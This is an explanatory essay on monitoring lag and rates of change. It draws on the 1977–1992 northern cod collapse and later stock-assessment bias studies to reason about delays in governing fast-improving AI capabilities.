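# Monitoring lag and rate of change in fisheries collapse and AI progress

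## Feedback loops, lag and rate of change

Monitoring lag is the time between a change in the world and a response from the people whose job is to watch for it. Fishery managers face it because nobody can count the fish in the sea, and months pass between a survey and a new catch limit. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) face it because testing a system, reporting the results and writing rules all take time, while developers keep building. People in both fields often respond to uncertainty by watching, learning and correcting, but this may not work when the fishery or technology changes faster than corrections arrive. The best-known failure is the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which Canada closed in 1992, years after overfishing had set in.

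### The loop and its three lags

A feedback loop of this kind has four steps. People measure something, interpret the measurement, decide what to do, and wait for the decision to take effect. Then they measure again.

In a fishery, a research vessel surveys the fish and crews report their catches. Scientists use this data to assess the stock, a minister or commission sets a limit on the next season's catch, and the boats land more or fewer fish. With AI, a developer or outside tester evaluates a model and someone writes a report on what the results mean. A regulator then makes a rule, or the company adds a safeguard or holds back a release, and developers and users change what they do. The AI loop is looser because many AI evaluations have no set date for a decision, while yearly catch limits require one on a known date.

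The delay in the loop has three parts. Observation lag is the time from a change until the people monitoring recognize it, which includes both measuring and interpreting. Decision lag is the time from recognition to a decision to act, and implementation lag is the time from that decision to its effect.

Economists have long used almost the same division. Milton Friedman argued that three delays would spoil government attempts to smooth out booms and slumps. The Future of Freedom Foundation's account of that debate lists them as the wait for statistics that reveal a problem, the wait for a change of policy, and the wait for the change to work through the economy. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Friedman's further complaint that economists could not predict well what the economy would do if left alone, or what an intervention would do to it. Cagan and Schwartz reviewed studies of how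 slowly money affects output, and likewise blamed long lags combined with poor forecasts. They also noted that a central bank's ability to change the money supply quickly does little good if the economy takes a long time to react. Forecasting is therefore one way to deal with lag, since a fishery manager who could reliably predict next year's stock would not have to wait for next year's survey.

Observation lag is easy to underestimate because some of it comes from the time between surveys. Suppose scientists survey a stock once a year and need three months to analyse the data. Their newest figure is three months old on the day they publish it and fifteen months old on the day before they publish the next one. Noise adds to the lag, because one low survey may be chance and a careful scientist will want another before announcing a decline.

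### How much changes during a lag

Systems analyst Donella Meadows listed the length of delays, relative to the rate of change, among the places to intervene in a system. She argued that people overreact when a delay is too short, which makes the system swing, and that a delay that is too long can make the swings grow. If damage becomes irreversible past some threshold, a long delay leads to overshoot and collapse. She also doubted that people can often do much to change delays.

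For steady exponential growth the relation is simple. Call the doubling time D (the time in which the quantity doubles) and the lag L. The lag contains L/D doublings, so during it the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Over a 12-month lag, a quantity grows by a factor of 2 if it doubles every 12 months, about 3.3 if it doubles every 7 months, and 8 if it doubles every 4 months. Researchers have estimated doubling times of both 7 and 4 months for one measure of AI capability.

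| Lag | Doubling time 12 months | Doubling time 7 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 4 | 10.8 | 64 |

Growth during a lag depends only on the ratio of the lag L to the doubling time D. If the doubling time drops from 12 months to 4, the people monitoring must cut a 12-month lag to 4 months to stay one doubling behind. The observation, decision and implementation lags add up, so their growth factors multiply. With a doubling time of 4 months and a lag of 4 months at each stage, total growth is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8-fold. In this calculation, a month saved at any stage reduces total growth by the same factor, so faster testing does little good if the decision is then delayed.

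The formula also shows how early people would have to act. If harm begins at level X, they must start responding by the time the quantity reaches X divided by 2^(L/D). With a lag of 12 months and a doubling time of 4 months, that is an eighth of X. There may be very little evidence of danger at that level, which would make it hard to argue for burdensome restrictions.

A decline works the same way, with a halving time in place of the doubling time. After a 12-month lag, a stock that halves every 12 months is down to 50% of its initial size, one that halves every 7 months to about 30%, and one that halves every 4 months to 12.5%.

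All this assumes a constant rate, but real rates vary. Fish stocks shrink unevenly as good and bad year-classes pass through, and AI progress may come in jumps. The unit of measurement also matters, because a model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

### The fishery terms

A stock is a population of fish that managers treat as one unit. A stock assessment is a periodic estimate of how many fish it contains and how hard people are fishing it. Scientists typically fit a population model to reported catches and to research surveys, in which a vessel fishes in a standard way at many places, including poor fishing grounds. Commercial boats supply a cheaper index, catch per unit effort (CPUE), which is the fish caught per hour or day of fishing. But crews go where the fish are, so CPUE can stay high while the stock shrinks if the remaining fish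 crowd together or the crews get better at finding them. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. It lengthens the observation lag without anyone noticing, because the data still arrive on time and look healthy.

The total allowable catch (TAC) is the yearly limit on the catch from a stock, usually set as a weight in tonnes. Inspectors can check landings against it at the dock, but the limit itself depends on the stock assessment. If the policy is to take 18% of the harvestable stock, and the assessment puts that stock at twice its true size, the boats will take 36% of the actual stock while everyone believes they are following the policy. A TAC that stays level while the stock shrinks has a similar effect, because the same tonnage is a larger share of what is left.

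Fishing mortality (F) is the continuously compounded annual rate at which fishing kills fish. If fishing were the only thing acting on the stock, a fraction e^(−F) would survive the year, so an F of 0.20 would remove about 18%. Fishing alone would halve the stock in 0.69/F years, which is about three and a half years at F = 0.20 and a little over eight months at F = 1. No real stock follows these figures exactly, because growth and breeding add fish and natural deaths remove them, but the figures show that heavy fishing can greatly reduce a stock between yearly assessments.

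F0.1 is a cautious target for fishing mortality. When a stock is lightly fished, each increase in fishing adds less than the last to the average yield from each young fish. F0.1 is the fishing mortality rate at which the gain from a little more fishing has fallen to a tenth of what it was when fishing was near zero. For northern cod, it was about 0.20.

### The AI terms

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and developers or regulators use it to judge the model's risks. Testers might check whether a model can find security holes in software or finish a long programming job. Like a trawl survey, an evaluation relies on a sample, with testers trying some tasks and inferring how the model would do on the rest. They can underestimate the model's abilities if they give it poor tools or too little time.

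One common summary of such tests is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon fails about half of one-hour tasks, so it isn't reliable at that length, and the hour refers to the human's working time rather than the model's. The measure is useful here because it has a doubling time. If horizons double every 4 months and a decision comes a year after researchers measure a one-hour horizon, the newest models will have horizons of about eight hours by the time of the decision.

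### Governing by correction

Iterate-and-learn governance means acting, observing the result and correcting, instead of settling the rules in advance. It comes from adaptive management, which ecologists such as C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed for fisheries and other natural resources in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that nobody understands an ecosystem well enough to set the right policy from the start, so managers should treat each policy as a trial and learn from it. But the approach works only if the results of each trial arrive while they still apply, and two older arguments about technology explain why they may come too late.

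The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects the main arguments. In his own chapter, Marchant attributes the gap both to exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower. In the formula, steady exponential growth leaves D constant, but slower institutions make L longer, so the technology changes by a larger factor before the law responds. As an example of inflexible law, Marchant cites a statute in which the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to update an ozone pollution standard periodically, but wrote requirements for meeting the standard that would become absurd once it changed.

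Marchant's remedies include faster rulemaking, mandatory reviews, laws that expire on a set date, and adaptive management. Expiry dates have a poor record, according to the same volume, because governments often renew the old rules without much thought. Andrew Askland, who wrote its introduction, argues that if law waits until a technology is close to use, the technology may already be too entangled with other systems for a better design to be possible. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, see the pacing problem in AI regulation but also warn of the opposite mistake, since detailed rules can freeze early assumptions into law.

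In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still change it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. If institutions were fast enough, the pacing problem would disappear, but the dilemma might not, because some harms only show up after wide use. Fisheries face a similar dilemma, because once owners have borrowed to buy boats and build processing plants, cutting the TAC threatens jobs and loans.

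Collingridge responded to his dilemma by asking how to keep decisions correctable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma and skip this part, which makes up most of his work. He favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can discover and remedy a mistake quickly and that the mistake leaves them only slightly worse off than the right choice would have. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He added that competition between firms or countries narrows the options and weakens criticism. He concluded that society ought to avoid decisions that it cannot take in small steps.

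Collingridge is therefore defending trial and error on one condition, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether AI meets it. The evidence from his warning signs is mixed. The data centres are enormous and expensive, but a company can withdraw within hours a model that runs on its own servers, unless it has published the model for others to copy. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but offered little guidance on who they are or how they would get it.

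### A framework for measuring governance lag

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes a way to measure governance lag for embodied AI, meaning AI systems with physical bodies, such as robots. Liu divides the lag into three parts and is mainly concerned with its effect on workers.

Observational lag is the time before deployments and their effects on people's tasks become reliably visible. Liu would assess it by how often firms report, how late the reports arrive, and what share of deployments standard disclosures cover. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as a regulatory review, retraining or action under competition law. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected. Observational lag corresponds roughly to observation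 lag, and institutional lag to decision lag. Distributive lag is narrower than implementation lag because it covers help for those who lose out but not changes in how developers build or test their systems.

Two details of the scheme are useful well beyond robots. First, Liu counts a response only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support, which excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. Second, he insists on coverage, because a government can respond promptly to every deployment it hears about and still lag badly if it hears about few of them. In his warehouse example, a deployment is easy to miss because robots take over moving the goods while workers go on picking and packing. Employment statistics show no change because everyone still has the same job, much as a hyperstable catch rate can hold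 steady while the fish stock declines.

Liu proposes a framework but reports no measured lag for any sector, and he says that direct data on the deployment of general-purpose robots remain thin. For the warehouse, he suggests a review when robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%, but he calls these thresholds illustrative and not empirically validated. His claim that governance lag is the biggest risk of embodied AI is therefore an argument about priorities. He reasons that lag determines whether people can catch the other harms in time, which is plausible but untested.

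### Where fish and AI differ

A falling fish stock and a rising AI capability relate to harm differently, although the formula treats them as mirror images. The decline of a fish stock is itself the harm, and if managers learn of it a year late, the fish are already gone. A rise in AI capability may lead to harm, depending on who uses the model, for what, and behind which safeguards, but it also brings the benefits that people build the models for. A regulator who learns a year late that models have improved eightfold on some measure cannot tell from the size of the change whether any harm has occurred.

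The remedies also differ. If managers close a fishery, the stock may recover. A halt to AI development would stop capabilities from rising but would not reverse the increase, and models that developers had already published would stay in circulation.

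## The northern cod record, 1977 to 1992

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. In the 1980s, offshore trawlers fished for them mainly in winter, when the cod gather in dense schools to spawn. Inshore crews worked in summer, when the cod come towards the coast to feed, and used traps, gillnets, longlines and handlines. The fishery was about five hundred years old, and in *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*, Schijns, Froese and colleagues regard it as having been sustainable until the industrial trawlers came.

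*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) traces the fall in the catch from about 800,000 tonnes (t) in 1968, when foreign fleets took most of it, to about 140,000 t in 1978. An international commission set total allowable catches (TACs) from 1973, but the fleets could not catch enough fish to reach them, and fishing mortality came close to 1.0. Baird, Bishop and Murphy all worked at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans. Baird and Bishop had written the 1987 assessment that proved badly wrong, so the paper partly explains their own mistake.

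### The 200-mile zone and the F0.1 policy

In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles from the coast and took over management of nearly all the northern cod. The government cut foreign allocations and adopted F0.1 as its target. Because the stock was so low, managers began below the target, at a fishing mortality of 0.16, and planned to stay there until the spawning stock had grown to between 1.2 and 1.8 million t. In 1983 scientists believed it had, and advised fishing at F0.1 from 1984.

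The total allowable catch (TAC) rose from 135,000 t in 1978 to 266,000 t in each year from 1984 to 1988, according to *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990). Leslie Harris, president of Memorial University of Newfoundland, chaired the panel that the fisheries minister appointed in 1989 to find out why the estimates had changed so much. He describes the mood of the early 1980s as euphoric.

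Boat owners invested accordingly. *Learning from History* (1996), a retrospective by the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC), which advised the minister, describes repeated warnings that the fleet of 1977 could already catch everything a rebuilt stock would yield. Owners nevertheless replaced wooden side trawlers with steel and fibreglass stern trawlers full of new electronics, and then had large loans to repay.

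Until 1988 the managers were following their policy as they understood it, but the stock estimates behind the TACs were too high.

### How scientists estimated the stock

The assessments used a method that estimated past stocks well but the current stock badly. Harris explains it with the 1982 year-class of cod, which crews would begin to catch in 1985. To estimate how many fish the year-class had at the start, scientists add up the catches from it until no more of its fish appear, then add an allowance for natural deaths. They would not have the full count until about 1995. For fish still in the sea, they had to assume a fishing mortality for the latest year and work back from it.

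A small error in that assumption greatly changes the stock estimate. In one of Harris's examples, boats land 150,000 t. If that is 25% of the stock, the stock is 600,000 t, but if it is 15%, the stock is 1,000,000 t. Anyone who underestimates fishing mortality therefore overestimates the stock and recommends too large a catch.

To choose a value, the scientists compared the model with the research survey and with the trawlers' CPUE. The survey always implied a smaller stock than CPUE did. Baird and colleagues say that the assessors usually chose a size midway between the two, and that nothing justified giving either source more weight. The statistical criteria did not help much, since each implied a different fishing mortality and the assessors did not apply them the same way every year.

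Taking the midpoint of the two estimates is reasonable if they err by similar amounts in opposite directions. If one is right and the other is badly wrong, the midpoint will be wrong too. Suppose the survey correctly implies 0.8 million t and CPUE implies 1.6 million t. The midpoint, 1.2 million t, is then 50% above the true stock.

### Why catch rates more than tripled

The trawlers' catch rate rose more than threefold between 1978 and 1985. The simplest way to read such a series is

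CPUE = q × N

where N is the size of the stock and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of fishing effort removes. CPUE tracks the stock only while q stays the same. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, make a similar point, that total catch divided by total effort works best as an index when vessel, gear, area and season make no significant difference.

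The northern cod index came mostly from foreign boats before 1978 and from Canadian boats afterwards, with only two years of overlap. Canadian crews were learning the offshore grounds in boats that kept getting better, so q rose. The stock was also growing, so some of the rise in CPUE was real. Baird and colleagues estimated in hindsight that the stock's biomass had increased about 2.5 times between the mid-1970s and 1984.

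Harris and his panel tested how much the early years of data affected the estimate of fishing mortality in 1988. They used CPUE alone and dropped one early year at a time. The estimate was 0.34 with data from 1978 onwards, 0.48 from 1982 and 0.57 from 1985, but it fell back to 0.45 with only the last two or three years. Including the early years had made fishing mortality look lower than it was. Nobody could have run this test in 1982, because it needed data from later years.

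A second mechanism, hyperstability caused by crowding, needs no change in the boats. A common way to write it is

CPUE = q × N^β

CPUE falls in proportion to the stock when β is 1, and more slowly when β is below 1. If β is 0.5, CPUE drops by only 50% when the stock has lost 75% of its fish. CPUE from trawlers that fish spawning schools may well understate a decline in this way.

Before 1985 the stock was growing and the index exaggerated its growth, so the rise in the index was not hyperstability in this sense. But by the mid-1980s, years of rising catch rates had made people slow to believe other evidence.

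### What people knew in 1986

Inshore catches had been falling since 1982. Inshore fishermen blamed trawlers for catching the cod offshore before the fish could reach the coast, while a group of department scientists blamed cold water for the poor season of 1985. The assessors had no index of inshore catch rates, so the stock estimate did not directly include the fishermen's experience. Harris repeatedly heard "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen" at the public hearings he later held.

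Scientists inside the department had doubts as well. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) reconstructs the events of that autumn from internal papers. George Winters, head of the department's Newfoundland division for herring-like fish, shellfish and marine mammals, wrote a short critique of the June 1986 assessment. He argued that scientists had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s, mainly because they relied too heavily on trawler catch rates.

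Winters also objected to the habit of choosing a midpoint. He wrote that the assessors had not seriously considered that both indices might be biased in the same direction, or that only one was biased and should be thrown out. He sided with the fishermen in the inshore dispute. He found that inshore catches were lower when the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock, and he blamed the failures on overfishing under TAC advice that had been too high for years.

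At about the same time, three biologists at Memorial University, Keats, Steele and Green, reviewed the assessments for the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association. They saw no evidence that the stock had grown since 1981–82 and thought nobody knew the true fishing mortality. They suspected that fishing was much too heavy for the stock to increase.

The Canadian Atlantic Fisheries Scientific Advisory Committee, the department scientists who drew up the official advice, considered these questions on 14 November 1986. The committee conceded that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock in every year since 1977. The F0.1 catches calculated from the revised figures were 30% to 70% lower than the catches it had advised. But the committee described the uncertainty as no worse than usual for cod, and repeated the June assessment's finding that the stock had been growing. It recommended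 research on fishing effort, discards and the biases in both indices. Hutchings and colleagues complain that the department did not do the most important of this work before the next assessment.

The committee's admission is the strongest evidence that the warning existed in 1986, because the committee was responsible for the advice, whereas Winters was one dissenter and an interest group had paid for the Memorial review. Still, a warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. The same document also contained the reassurance, and a reader at the time could have taken either as its main message.

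### The 1987 assessment

Then the autumn 1986 survey found far more cod than any earlier survey. For once the survey and the catch rates roughly agreed, and both suggested a healthy stock.

The assessors knew that a stock could not have grown so much in one year, but Baird and colleagues explain why they believed the figure anyway. Bottom water had been colder in 1984 and 1985 than in any other survey year, and the surveys had also found fewer flatfish, which the fleets hardly fished. The cold seemed to have kept fish away from the survey nets, making the counts for those two years too low. If so, the jump to 1986 was mostly the counts returning to normal.

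Later analysis showed that they were partly right. The 1984 and 1985 figures were too low, but the 1986 figure was much too high. Harris suspected that a change in the timing of the 1986 survey had caused the error. With so few years of data, one wrong figure could substantially change the assessment.

The 1987 assessment put the biomass of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million t and fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly on target. By 1990 the department's scientists believed that the 1986 biomass had been about 60% of the earlier estimate, or roughly 0.9 million t.

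Baird and colleagues give two figures for the F0.1 catch that this assessment implied for 1988, 266,000 t in their abstract and about 290,000 t in their text. They describe the larger figure as some 10% above the TACs of the previous four or five years. Harris gives the TAC for those years as 266,000 t, and 10% more is about 293,000 t. The text is therefore consistent with the other records, and the abstract probably repeats the TAC by mistake. If so, the 1988 TAC of 266,000 t was slightly below what the scientists thought safe, and managers had reason to think they were being careful.

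### From the reversal to the closure

By autumn 1988 the commercial catch rate had fallen further and the 1986 survey looked doubtful. The assessors also had a new method, ADAPT, which compared the model with the survey separately for each age of fish and left less room for judgement. They concluded that they had overestimated the stock. Early in 1989, with complete data for 1988, they confirmed this and calculated an F0.1 catch for 1989 of 125,000 t, less than half the existing TAC.

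The minister set the 1989 TAC at 235,000 t, which the scientists expected to keep the biomass roughly stable. In February he appointed the Harris panel. Reported catches for the year were about 250,000 t.

Harris delivered his final report in February 1990. He found that fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977 and was now 0.45 or higher. He wanted it below 0.30 immediately and at 0.20 as soon as feasible. Yet he saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival and wrote that nothing drastic had happened to its biomass up to then. He warned that the next few year-classes were weak and that the stock would decline if catches stayed where they were. Although his review exposed the error, he did not anticipate that the fishery would close within two and a half years.

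In 1990 the scientific advisory committee gave three options for the 1991 TAC: 100,000 t for fishing at the F0.1 target, 150,000 t under a compromise rule, and 170,000 t for fishing at twice the target. It also said there was no need to come down to the target in 1991. Because of that advice, a second committee, made up of industry and government representatives, left out the lowest option when it met in Montreal in October. It debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 t, the last of which meant no change. Hutchings and colleagues note that its members had little information about how likely the stock was to grow under any of these options. The minister chose 190,000 t, which was more than the scientific committee's highest option.

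The government announced the closure on 2 July 1992. In Newfoundland and Labrador about 30,000 people lost their jobs, 12% of the province's workforce.

### The 50 percent rule

The compromise in the 1990 advice was the "50 percent rule", under which managers set next year's TAC halfway between this year's TAC and the F0.1 catch. The rule spares crews and fish plants a sudden cut, and if the F0.1 catch stays constant, the TAC's excess over it halves every year. The rule works less well when the stock is shrinking, because the F0.1 catch shrinks too.

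The table starts from 1990 conditions, with a TAC of 200,000 t and an F0.1 catch of 100,000 t for the following year. It then applies the rule for four years in three invented cases. Figures are in thousands of tonnes, written as TAC/F0.1 catch.

| Year | F0.1 catch steady | Falls 20% a year | Halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 / 100 | 150 / 100 | 150 / 100 |
| 2 | 125 / 100 | 115 / 80 | 100 / 50 |
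| 3 | 113 / 100 | 90 / 64 | 63 / 25 |
| 4 | 106 / 100 | 70 / 51 | 38 / 12.5 |

In the steady case, the TAC is within 6% of the target after four years. With a decline of 20% a year, the TAC never comes down to the target and settles at about a third above the F0.1 catch. If the stock halves every year, the TAC is 1.5 times the F0.1 catch in the first year and three times in the fourth, although managers have cut it by a third or more in each of the last three years. The ratio keeps rising by 0.5 a year for as long as the decline lasts.

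If the F0.1 catch changes by a factor g each year, the ratio of the TAC to that catch converges only when g is greater than one half, and its limit is g/(2g − 1). This calculation makes the rule look better than it is, because it leaves out the extra damage that the excess catch does to the stock.

The minister cut the TAC more slowly than the 50 percent rule would have. In 1989 the gap between the old TAC and the F0.1 catch was 141,000 t, and he cut the TAC by 31,000 t, or 22% of the gap. In 1991 the gap was 100,000 t, and he cut the TAC by 10,000 t. Under the rule, the TACs would have been about 195,000 t in 1989 and 150,000 t in 1991. The rule was a poor one for a collapsing stock, but it cannot explain why the catch stayed so high.

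### How long each lag lasted

Measured from the committee's admission in November 1986, the observation lag was about two years, the time the assessors took to accept the error and act on it in their advice. The decision lag, from that advice to the closure, was another three years and eight months.

Other ways of dating the lags are defensible. Overfishing relative to the target began in 1977, which would make the observation lag eleven years. If recognition is dated to 1986, when the committee wrote the problem down, the observation lag is nine years and the decision lag is more than five and a half. The choice of recognition date depends on whether an institution has recognised a problem when some of its scientists have, or only when its official estimate changes. In every version, years of delay followed the change in the official estimate.

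The estimates available to Harris show that biomass declined only slightly between 1984 and 1988, although the number of fish fell more clearly because few young fish were joining the stock. The stock collapsed afterwards, in the years when everyone had the corrected figures.

A rough calculation shows how much fishing could reduce a group of cod in that time. It assumes the cod are old enough to be fully exposed to fishing and leaves out other causes of death.

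| Period | Left at the target, F = 0.20 | Left at F = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 to autumn 1988 | 67% | 41% |
| Autumn 1988 to July 1992 | 48% | 19% |

Of every hundred adult cod alive in autumn 1988, fishing at Harris's rate would have left 19 by the closure, compared with 48 at the target rate. These figures leave out growth, young fish and natural deaths, so they are not estimates of the stock. The fishing rate may have been higher by the end. The FRCC estimated that fishing mortality on Atlantic groundfish before the closures was about four times natural mortality, which for cod would mean a rate of roughly 0.8.

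Hindcasts of the stock are also uncertain. In the assessment that Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reviewed in March, the estimated spawning stock is 2.3 times the level below which the department considers a stock seriously depleted, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.7. The scientists had to leave out recent tagging data to make the model stable from year to year. Any estimate of the tonnes lost to a particular year of delay should carry a wide margin of error.

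### Rival explanations

The northern cod collapse alone cannot show how much delay contributed to it, because between 1986 and 1992 the water turned cold, recruitment was poor, fishing was heavy and the assessments changed. The record can show that people had information and did not act on it, but how the stock would have responded if Canada had cut the TAC to 125,000 t in 1989 is open to argument.

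Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, questions the best-known lesson of the case. He re-estimated the historical stock from the research surveys alone and compared these estimates with ones that also used commercial catch rates. Including the catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

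That result fits the sequence of events better than the popular account does. The figure that most misled the 1987 assessors came from the research survey, so dropping CPUE would not have removed it. By 1989 the official estimates were much lower, but the TAC stayed far above the advised level. Misleading catch rates help explain the first delay but explain little of the second, longer one.

Rose and Kulka argued that northern cod packed together as they declined, which kept trawler catch rates up. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, add that the cod shifted southward in the early 1990s. The competing explanation was that the fleet had fished out one local population after another, so the survivors only appeared to have moved. If the fish moved, an index from boats that followed them would give little information about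 the waters they had left. The shift also suggests that something besides fishing was affecting the cod, though moving would not by itself have killed them.

The role of recruitment is harder to judge. Baird and colleagues attributed the decline of the late 1980s to the year-classes of 1983 and 1984, among the weakest in a 28-year series. The FRCC also thought recruitment was below average for most Canadian cod during the 1980s, even where spawners were plentiful. In 1997, however, Ransom Myers and colleagues argued that recruitment failure was not the cause of the collapse.

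The two positions are closer than they look. The F0.1 policy should have enabled the stock to withstand a run of weak year-classes, because a lightly fished stock keeps older fish in reserve. Harris observed that good year-classes had kept the stock growing until 1984 despite fishing at twice the target. When those year-classes ran out, the stock could no longer sustain the same fishing. Bad luck with recruitment may explain the timing of the collapse, but it would have done less damage if the assessments had been right.

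The case that cold water contributed to the collapse is stronger. *Climate hiccups and fisheries management headaches*, a post on a 2025 study by Cyr and colleagues, gives 1991 as the coldest year since proper ocean monitoring began after the Second World War. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed at the same time, and so did groundfish that no fleet was targeting. Overfishing of cod does not easily explain these collapses. Over the 75 years it covers, the study finds that fish productivity in the region rises and falls with the climate. The post also notes that heavy fishing makes a cold period worse, so the findings do not rule out fishing as a cause.

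Seals may have added to natural deaths. FRCC cites an estimate that harp seals ate 88,000 t of Atlantic cod in the northern cod's range in 1994, a small part of what they ate, but this was after the collapse. For another stock, in the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, department scientists concluded in 1995 that heavier fishing was probably the main cause, rather than seals or cold water.

If many cod would have died of cold in 1991 anyway, closing the fishery in 1989 would have saved fewer of them, which weakens the argument that delay caused the collapse. But natural causes also make it more important to act quickly, because a stock declining for two reasons shrinks further while people are deciding.

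Foreign boats also caught northern cod outside the 200-mile line, where some of the stock strayed and Canada had no authority. Harris reports that in 1986 an international body proposed a limit of about 36,000 t for European Community fleets there, but those countries reported landing about 100,000 t. A lower Canadian TAC would not have reduced that catch.

### Did the department suppress the uncertainty?

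The most serious charge from Hutchings and colleagues is that the department kept scientific disagreement from the people who needed to hear it. Assessment documents usually gave one consensus view of the stock, with no range around it. The reports containing scientists' detailed advice were not public. Department scientists outside the assessment group could not get the survey data, and officials ordered staff not to discuss politically sensitive matters in public. In 1995, officials reprimanded a scientist who had told a newspaper that overfishing alone explained the collapse, although much peer-reviewed research agreed with him. The three critics fault the system rather than individuals.

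Department officials dismissed the Memorial review as superficial, because it took only four weeks, and as biased towards the association that sponsored it. A later chair of the advisory committee's steering group recalled that the analysis "was somewhat naive. It was easy for us to discount it". An assistant deputy minister wrote in 1993 that the science documents did not compare policy options because policy decisions belonged to the minister, not to public servants. The letter of reprimand accused the scientist of giving an unbalanced picture and disregarding his colleagues' conclusions.

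Harris's experience and a later account by Baird and colleagues also suggest that the department did not plan to hide the state of the stock. Harris praised the staff for giving his panel all the data it asked for, and blamed the error on short data series, overconfidence and weak peer review. Baird and colleagues wrote frankly about what they had got wrong.

But institutions can fail to pass on uncertainty without anyone planning to hide it. The scientists' doubts of November 1986 did not reach the public as doubts, and in October 1990 the industry and government committee never considered the F0.1 catch. Such failures seem to explain the slow decisions better than the wrong estimates, because the 1986 survey misled even people who had all the data. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, still found the question of political influence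 troubling thirty years after the closure.

When the government closed the fishery, it expected the moratorium to last two years, apparently based on a graph in its press release that showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold by 1994. The graph's "high" and "low" lines came from two different models and were not a statistical range. Both implied that the spawning stock would more than double each year, whereas published estimates of its growth rate ran from 9% to 19% a year. At those rates, a sixfold increase takes between ten and twenty years. The fishery reopened in 2024, after the department revised the threshold it uses to judge the stock.

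## Later corrections to stock assessments across 230 fisheries

The 1987 assessment of northern cod proved far too high. To find out whether such a mistake is typical, researchers need to compare the original assessments of many stocks with later estimates for the same years.

Edgar, Bates and colleagues made this comparison for 230 stocks in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, published in *Science* in August 2024. The paper covers 128 species or groups of species, including most of the world's largest fisheries.

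### How the comparison works

The 230 stocks had 986 assessments in total. The latest one for each stock served as the benchmark, which left 756 older assessments to check. The researchers took each older assessment's estimate for its final year, because managers rely on that figure when they set catches, and compared it with the hindcast for the same year in the latest assessment. If the older estimates tend to be higher than the hindcasts, or tend to be lower, the assessments have a retrospective bias.

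The main measure was relative biomass, the weight of spawning fish as a fraction of the largest weight in the stock's record. Managers would prefer to compare a stock with its size before fishing began, but most assessments do not estimate that. The two figures agreed closely for the 38 stocks that had both. Edgar and colleagues called a stock overfished if its relative biomass was below 0.4 and collapsed if it was below 0.1.

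The researchers use Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska as an example. The 2014 assessment and the latest assessment both estimate the stock's spawning biomass in 2014. The error is the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier estimate to the later one. It is positive if the 2014 assessors overestimated the stock and negative if they underestimated it. With logarithms, a twofold overestimate and a twofold underestimate cancel out in an average. The researchers calculate the error in peak biomass in the same way and subtract it from the 2014 error to get the error in relative biomass.

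Estimates of this stock for the same year differed by a factor of 1.49 between one assessment and the next. After a downward revision of that size, a catch that managers had planned as 20% of the stock would have been about 30%.

Revisions of this size fell far outside the uncertainty ranges in the individual assessments. Those ranges usually reflect random variation within one model and omit uncertainty about the choice of model and its fixed inputs. The average factor across all 230 stocks was 1.40, so Pacific cod was not unusual.

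### How large the errors were

The older assessments overstated relative biomass, and so understated depletion, for 152 of the 230 stocks (66%). They understated relative biomass for 77 stocks. On average, they overstated it by 11.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Most of this came from overestimating current biomass, by 9.8%, and errors in estimated peak biomass contributed little.

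Some errors were much larger than the average. Half of the older estimates were between 0.90 and 1.32 times the later figure, but 17% were more than 1.5 times the later figure and 8.5% were more than double it. Overestimates were typical, but the 1987 estimate for northern cod was about 1.7 times the later one, which would put it in the highest sixth.

The error also depended on the state of the stock. In the researchers' statistical model, 14 years of hindsight halved the estimated relative biomass of a collapsed stock, so the original estimate had been about double the revised one. For a stock at its peak, the same hindsight raised the estimate by 23%. Assessments tended to be more biased where the sea was warming quickly and less biased where scientists had long data series. Among overfished stocks, assessments were more consistent for valuable species than for cheap ones. But when the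 researchers removed the data after 2010, only the link between hindsight and depletion remained statistically significant.

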